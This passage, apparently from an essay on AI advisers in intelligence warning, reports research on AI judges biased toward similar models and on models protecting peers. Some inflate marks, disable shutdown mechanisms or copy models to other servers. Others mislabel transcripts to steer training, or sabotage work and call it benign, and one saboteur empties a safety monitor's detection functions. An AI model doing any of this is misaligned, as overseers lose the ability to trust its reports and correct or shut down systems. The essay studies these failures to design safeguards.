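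They then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Models that were more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble one another, but after allowing for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41.

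Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. In that study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the models. These models are old, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test of newer ones. It found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors, but with only 12 such questions the result was not statistically significant.

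Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether models favour their own answers or those of related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, the bias fell by about 8 per cent, so hiding the names would give little protection. But *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that leading models favoured their own families. A service would have to measure the bias on the kind of file its adviser will judge.

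The prime minister's adviser may also have to judge what its own copies have done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated an action as safer when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's hidden instruction. The effect was strongest just after the model had produced the action. Models usually identified the risk when shown the same action in a new conversation. A service can therefore reduce this bias easily by showing the adviser each record in a new conversation, without saying whose it is.

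### Models that protect other models

A model can favour familiar text without having any goal, but in experiments some models have slanted assessments to keep another model running. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by a team under the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, reports this behaviour in all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a job at a fictional AI company, either grading another model's work or managing the files that contained the other model. The first model read company documents describing its past dealings with the other one. If it did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down, and nobody asked it to prevent that.

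Some models raised another model's poor marks to keep it above the threshold for shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. Some models cheated only when they believed nobody was watching. Others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials in which it had previously worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to carry out tasks that would lead to a shutdown and called them unethical, which an official would at least notice.

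The 99.7 per cent figure is for disabling a shutdown mechanism, so it does not show how often models inflate marks. The scenarios also made the consequences of a bad mark obvious. In March 2026, Google DeepMind found that models almost never schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Song says her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team does not know why the models protected one another. They may have been playing a role, copying patterns in their training data or applying their training against harm too broadly, or they may have had a real inclination to preserve other models.

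Warning services don't yet know whether an adviser would do this in ordinary work, where an unfavorable report usually leads less directly to a shutdown. But an adviser assessing its own developer's next model would probably know that a finding of danger could stop the model's release.

### Labels that depend on their consequences

Lynch and colleagues isolated the effect of consequences by changing a single sentence. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction to help with either mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judge labelled each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the operator's instructions, and the right answer was always "non-compliant". The researchers told the judge that its company would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to behave that way. Each judge gave 90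 answers.

| Judge | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |

When the researchers kept the transcripts and the right answer the same but reversed the consequence, so that the company would train against transcripts labelled "compliant", Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 per cent and Mythos Preview's from 86 to 17 per cent. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the transcript showed a refusal, but that a truthful label would teach future models to obey harmful orders.

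A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude models' errors to between 7 and 23 per cent, partly because several then declined to answer. With the original definition and a formal option to decline, they still gave wrong labels in 4 to 27 per cent of cases.

The same thing happened when a model carried out a whole audit before giving its verdict. Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. With the consequence reversed, the models mislabelled none of 30 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 accurately reported the refusal and then put the wrong label at the end. A prime minister who reads only the key judgement could not have caught this error, which was visible from the full report.

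Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts on subjects that Claude models often treat as moral questions, and did not search equally for subjects that might sway other companies' models. The table therefore does not show that GPT-5.5 is generally a more honest judge. Many people would sympathise with the Claude models' reasons, but the service cannot use a label as evidence of what happened if the label depends on the judge's preferred outcome.

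Officials can check their own adviser for this as they would for agreement with the office, by running each file twice, once with a sentence saying that a finding of danger will lead to the system's withdrawal and once with a sentence saying that it will lead only to further study. If the verdict changes, they should not rely on it. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence, because the adviser may guess the consequence whatever they write. Mythos Preview mislabelled 28 per cent of its answers even when the researchers left that sentence out.

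### What an AI auditor and a person each found

AI assessors can still be very useful, as an Anthropic experiment in January 2026 showed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal work. They trained three saboteurs from it, which sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when working for Anthropic. They added two models not trained to sabotage anything and asked an auditor to sort all five without knowing which was which.

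An AI auditing agent put the models through about 2,100 test conversations, scored each one and wrote summaries. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He correctly judged which of the five models were saboteurs. He put the chance that each of the three saboteurs was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent, and below 50 per cent for each of the other two.

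The AI auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined the notes. If 10 of 400 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.2. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations the AI had scored highest and recognising which ones mattered. The AI had also created the situations that exposed these two saboteurs.

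In separate measurements, the researchers used the model from which they had made the three saboteurs to grade the work of the saboteurs and the harmless models. It found clear sabotage by all three saboteurs and none by the harmless models, so a model does not always fail to report sabotage by models derived from it. But when the same model served as a monitor during the audit, it once gave a clearly false and misleading report, although nobody had trained it to sabotage anything.

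The test was easy in some ways, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance that looks like honest error to be much harder to catch, and had not seen their AI auditor investigate it effectively. The test was unusually hard in another way, because the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models do. With the public Sonnet 4.5 for comparison, the AI auditor would have found all three saboteurs on its own.

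People can also correct an AI assessor that raises false alarms. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute tested four Claude models in 297 scenarios where they acted as researchers at AI companies. An AI judge flagged some cases as apparent sabotage, but staff read them and attributed them all to the judge's errors. They found no spontaneous sabotage, although the models could distinguish the tests from real use when asked.

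The institute also gave the models tasks that an earlier model had already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after reading earlier reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as benign in 65 per cent of those cases. An AI adviser that takes over files slanted by its predecessor might likewise continue to slant them.

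### Companies that use their own models to rate themselves

Anthropic uses Claude to build new models and also to measure how much of that work Claude does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate for August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how much AI had contributed to each kind of task, and separate Claude judges rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

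Such a figure may influence whether governments try to slow the company down, so the company and its model may both have a stake in it. It is hard to tell which way the judges would be biased. They might overstate Claude's role if they favour its work, or understate it if they expect a high figure to lead to restrictions.

Human assessment of AI systems also has weaknesses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They had an interest in the answer and were too few to examine 15,000 tasks.

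The shortage of people is worse in monitoring. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, reports that more than 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at once in August. The company's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take about 420 full-time reviewers. A large AI company could afford that, but it might struggle to find enough people who can recognise subtle sabotage.

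People can check an average by reading a random sample. If outsiders rated 100 randomly chosen tasks and weighted them equally, they could estimate what share Claude leads, give or take about 9 percentage points. Sampling is much less useful for finding rare misconduct. If one transcript in 10,000 contained sabotage, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including any. To find rare sabotage, people have to rely on an AI to rank the transcripts, as Bowman did, and they would miss any that the AI ranked low.

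Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. This would reduce the company's conflict of interest, but evaluators who used Claude to search the records would still depend on Claude's judgement of other Claude models.

The prime minister has no such access, but she can treat her adviser's warnings and reassurances differently. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the new version is dangerous. An unbiased adviser would object to 80 per cent of dangerous versions and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A protective adviser would withhold three-quarters of those objections.

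| Adviser | Chance of danger if it objects | Chance of danger if it approves |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 47% | 2.4% |
| Protective | 47% | 8.4% |

She can therefore take an objection from either adviser seriously, but approval from a protective one should hardly reassure her. This assumes that the adviser is biased in favour of the new version. If it were trying to avoid replacement, as some models in Song's experiments tried to avoid shutdown, it might invent objections, and she could no longer rely on those either.

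## What independent sources and rival advisers add

If the prime minister cannot rely on one AI adviser's warnings or its reassurances, she could buy two more from other companies. Suppose each of the three withholds one warning in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three stay silent about the same threat is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or once in 1,000 threats. But suppose that in 5 per cent of cases a single cause silences all three, such as a satellite that was pointing elsewhere. For each adviser's total to remain 10 per cent, it must fail on its own in about 5.3 per cent of the other cases (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10). All three then stay silent in

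0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

of cases, or about once in 20. That is fifty times as often, although each adviser tested alone would look exactly as good as before.

A fourth adviser with the same weakness would cut the figure from 5.01 to 5.00 per cent. An embassy that finds only 20 per cent of threats, but finds them by talking to people in the neighbour's capital, would cut it to 4.0 per cent.

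Correlated errors are errors that several advisers make together because they share data, training or motives. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as the tests of AI judges showed. A service can also cause correlated errors itself by giving all three advisers the same 200 selected items, setting the same threshold for reporting, or letting the same analysts rate their drafts. These causes are easier to remove than similarities in training. Human advisers can also fail together. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching US intelligence officers to stay silent. Consulting ten analysts adds little to consulting one if they all fear for their jobs.

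The prime minister also needs a rule for combining the advisers' warnings. Suppose each adviser raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet months, independently of the others.

| She responds when | Threats missed | Quiet months with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Her only adviser warns | 10% | 5% |
| Any of three warns | 5.0% | 14% |
| At least two of three warn | 5.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring warnings from at least two of three advisers before raising an alarm can still produce a false alarm, because a large military exercise could fool all three at once. The rule would also discard a warning from a lone adviser that had the one good source.

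*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) found that British officials were more willing to trust findings from AI when sources that did not use AI agreed. That is sensible only if the other source is independent of the AI. An ambassador who reads the AI adviser's brief before writing her cable, for example, may repeat what the brief said.

### Human rivals

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", in which officials who hold different views argue before the president while a neutral manager keeps the debate fair. He required that no side have a large advantage in information, influence or analytical skill, that the president take part, and that there be time to argue. The CIA meeting about Curveball failed the first requirement, because the doubter could not match the specialist's technical evidence. George's evidence was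 case studies of American decisions, which cannot separate the effect of the debate from the effect of a careful president.

After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israel gave the Mossad, the foreign ministry, the security service and the regional military commands their own analysts, and military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office. According to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), the office is staffed by experienced officers whom the analysts respect. They write papers against the official assessments and send them straight to the director and all major decision-makers. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo, though few do. Kuperwasser suggests this may be because the official assessment already includes their views. He thought the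 system protected diversity of opinion, but he had run the research division that the office criticised.

The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate office warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two were written warnings sent to all senior military and political decision-makers. The office did its job, but its warnings still failed. By then it had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

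The weight the memos deserved is hard to judge without knowing how often the office had warned of attacks that never came. Suppose it writes an alarming memo before 60 per cent of attacks but also, because its job is to disagree, in 30 per cent of quiet months. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a memo raises a 2 per cent chance of attack to about 4 per cent. In the earlier example, that would justify dispersing aircraft but not calling up the reserves. If the office always disagreed, the ratio would be 1, and the prime minister could learn only from its arguments, not from the fact that it objected.

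American officials raised similar objections when the CIA's director, William Colby, wanted an "automatic challenge" to the consensus after the October 1973 war. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, describes more than a year of studies. Some officials said the deadlines for White House papers were too tight for a challenge. Others thought someone knowingly playing a role would drift towards extreme positions, or asked what a policymaker could do with an objection the agencies themselves did not believe. One option was a new office as large as the whole staff of senior officers who oversaw the national estimates. According to the official study, managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. Marchio found no record that Colby ever made a decision.

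In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board won approval for a contest between government analysts and outside "B Teams" on three questions about the Soviet Union. Marchio writes that the teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and wrote a long polemic that soon leaked.

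Pipes's team, the one most people now mean by "Team B", made its own errors. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number. When it found no sign of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, it suggested the Soviets might have deployed one anyway, although missing evidence should usually make a claim less likely. Its defenders reply that it was right about how seriously Soviet generals planned to fight a nuclear war, but that claim is harder to check.

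A leader who automatically gives a rival's estimate half the weight can end up worse off than with one adviser. If an accurate adviser puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent and a hard-line rival puts it at 70, averaging the two gives 40. Marchio notes that the 2005 commission on Iraq's weapons still wanted contrarian groups, but warned against groups that only ever take a harder line. The two quieter teams had narrow technical questions, where evidence could settle more of the argument.

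### Debate between AI systems

An AI system can write the opposing case in minutes, so tight deadlines, which Colby's colleagues raised as an objection, need not rule it out. AI researchers have studied this since 2018 as "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for an answer that may be wrong.

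Khan and colleagues obtained the best-known early result in 2024 by having models debate questions about a story that only the models could read. A program marked which quotations came from the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for judges without help. The prime minister is in a similar position, since she cannot read the file but her staff can check a quotation.

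A rival with access to the whole file can also directly correct selective presentation, although neither adviser can supply evidence that was never collected. In the earlier example of ten reports, a rival who wanted to win the argument would produce the six that the adviser left out, and the prime minister's estimate would fall from 90 to 12 per cent.

Later studies tested people who already held a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate moved people towards the truth about COVID-19 more effectively than a single adviser who was right half the time, though the effect depended on what they had believed and how strongly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on little-known scientific developments with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false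 belief. People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51 to 49 per cent with a single adviser.

Part of the debate group's gain may have come from happening to score low at the start, and even after the debate the group was wrong 42 per cent of the time. Combining several people's answers, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy to 65 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

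When weaker AI models did the judging, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. Going from three AI judges to seven did not help. In panels of seven identical models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 9 per cent. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11 per cent of the time and a wrong one 28 per cent. A service that wants a panel of AI judges should therefore pay for different models before it pays for more judges.

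*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the critic choose whether to agree with an answer, so its objections carried more information than those of a devil's advocate, who has to object. On coding and logic problems, debate helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often they rejected right ones. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a judge can test a program far more easily than a claim about a president's intentions.

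The same study found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), however, reports that an extra rebuttal helped a weak judge when developers used debate to train models. But the judge became less reliable as training continued, and a model trained without an opponent learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was already convinced.

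*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) examined debates on questions with no known right answer, the kind most like those in strategic warning. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second had a significant advantage. Models also preferred to defend the position that suited the judge's stated outlook over the one they had favoured beforehand. If the service lets two advisers choose their sides, both may therefore defend the position that suits the prime minister's outlook.

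A rival adviser moderately reduces how well aligned a state needs its AI adviser to be. Suppose officials reject half of all harmful briefs unaided. A rival exposes 60 per cent of those they would have accepted, and officials believe it half the time. The catch rate then rises from 50 to 65 per cent, and the state can tolerate 2.9 times as much bad advice as it could with no check, compared with 2 times when officials work unaided. If the rival shares the first adviser's blind spots and exposes only 30 per cent, the state can tolerate 2.4 times as much.

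### What US analytic standards would demand

American intelligence agencies already have rules against many of the faults that a rival adviser would look for. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets out these rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Its directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, defers to the same rules on analytic bias.

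| What Directive 203 requires | What an AI adviser would have to print | What a program could check |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | How many separate sources support each judgement, and their records | Most of it, against the file |
| State likelihood in fixed terms, and confidence in a separate sentence | "Very unlikely", then how good the evidence is | The wording, but not whether the odds are right |
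| Separate evidence from assumptions | "We assume they will not attack without bombers" | Little, since the adviser may omit an assumption |
| Assess plausible alternatives | The case for an exercise, a bluff and an attack | That alternatives appear, but not that they are fair |
| Acknowledge significant contrary information | The reassuring reports as well as the alarming ones | Nothing, unless it can search the whole file |
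| Explain any change from earlier judgements | What moved the estimate since last week | The change, but not always the reason |

Under the first rule, Colin Powell would have seen how much of the case for mobile factories rested on one man. The third would have required Moscow's analysts to state the premise behind RYAN, that America might attack if it became much stronger. But an adviser can satisfy the fourth by describing a weak alternative and dismissing it. The fifth rule is the most important protection against selective presentation, but a reader who has only the brief can't enforce it.

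The fixed terms are too coarse at the low probabilities that matter most in strategic warning. "Almost no chance" covers everything from 1 to 5 per cent, so a prime minister who should mobilise at 2 per cent could read the same words whether the probability was 1 per cent or 4. The adviser would have to add a number to distinguish the two.

### Reading the raw reports

A leader can also bypass the adviser and read the intercepts herself. Churchill insisted on seeing them all when he became prime minister in 1940, until his officials explained that there were far too many. He settled for a daily selection from the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, so somebody still chose what he saw. Martin argues more generally that officials lack the capacity to process what agencies collect. The Cyprus crisis of 1974 also showed that leaders who read raw reports may neglect better analysis.

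A random sample of the file avoids the adviser's selection. At two minutes each, an officer can read 100 of the week's 20,000 items in a little over three hours. If 5 per cent of the file is alarming, her sample will usually contain between one and nine alarming items, and she will know that a brief built only from such items does not represent the file. But she has only a 1 in 200 chance of seeing any particular report, so to find a single hidden warning she needs to be able to search the file without going through the adviser.

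### Vetting the adviser

Intelligence services vet people before showing them secrets, and some researchers want similar checks for AI models. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that models now run on classified US networks, while most rules on insiders apply only to people. They want agencies to test each model in the setting where they will use it, monitor it continuously, and decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke its access.

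Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, describe the tests as a "background check". Agencies would write down the results they expect, start with unclassified, low-stakes work and move up gradually. The tests would look for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage, lying and deliberate underperformance. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that no test can guarantee that a model is reliable. Their employer, Apollo Research, develops tests of this kind, so it has an interest in the proposal.

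The eight do not include the selective presentation of true evidence, so a warning service would have to add its own tests for that. Vetting also fails with people. Aldrich Ames passed two lie-detector tests while working for Moscow.

A safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, requires more of the developer. For a warning adviser, the developer would have to show how often it slants or withholds evidence on each kind of question, and the service would have to show how much of that its officials catch. One sketch of a safety case relies on debate during training to make models honest. Elasky and colleagues note that it also depends on assumptions about how training turns out and about arguments too convoluted for a judge to follow.

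The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some earlier restrictions.

### Costs, and what a crisis allows

The costs below are rough, and they assume a service as small as the prime minister's.

| Measure | Time and staff | Secrecy | Room for it in a crisis |
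|---|---|---|---|
| Separate source for a second adviser | Years to build, and the most expensive | A new source to protect | Yes, if it already exists |
| Multiple advocacy | Hours of leaders' time and a neutral manager | Few extra readers | If the crisis lasts days |
| Devil's advocate office | Several of the best officers, permanently | They need nearly every report | Yes, as a short memo |
| Outside rival team | Months | Outsiders read secret files and may leak | No |
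| One AI critique | Minutes to write, longer to check | A second model sees the file | Yes |
| Directive 203's rules | Longer briefs and staff to review them | Describing a source may expose it | Yes, in a shorter form |
| Random sample of raw reports | About three hours a week | One more reader of raw reports | Yes, with a smaller sample |
| Vetting or a safety case | Weeks or months for each new model | Realistic tests need secret files | No |

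Secrecy makes independence harder to achieve in most of these cases, because when fewer people and systems are allowed to see a report, fewer can contradict the adviser about it.

A crisis is also the worst time to discover that the adviser has failed its vetting. If a monitor flags the adviser two days before a possible attack, somebody else has to read the material. A second model could take over at once, unless it has the same fault. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day, at two minutes an item, would read about 9,600 items in those two days, just under half of one week's material, so they would have to choose which items to read.
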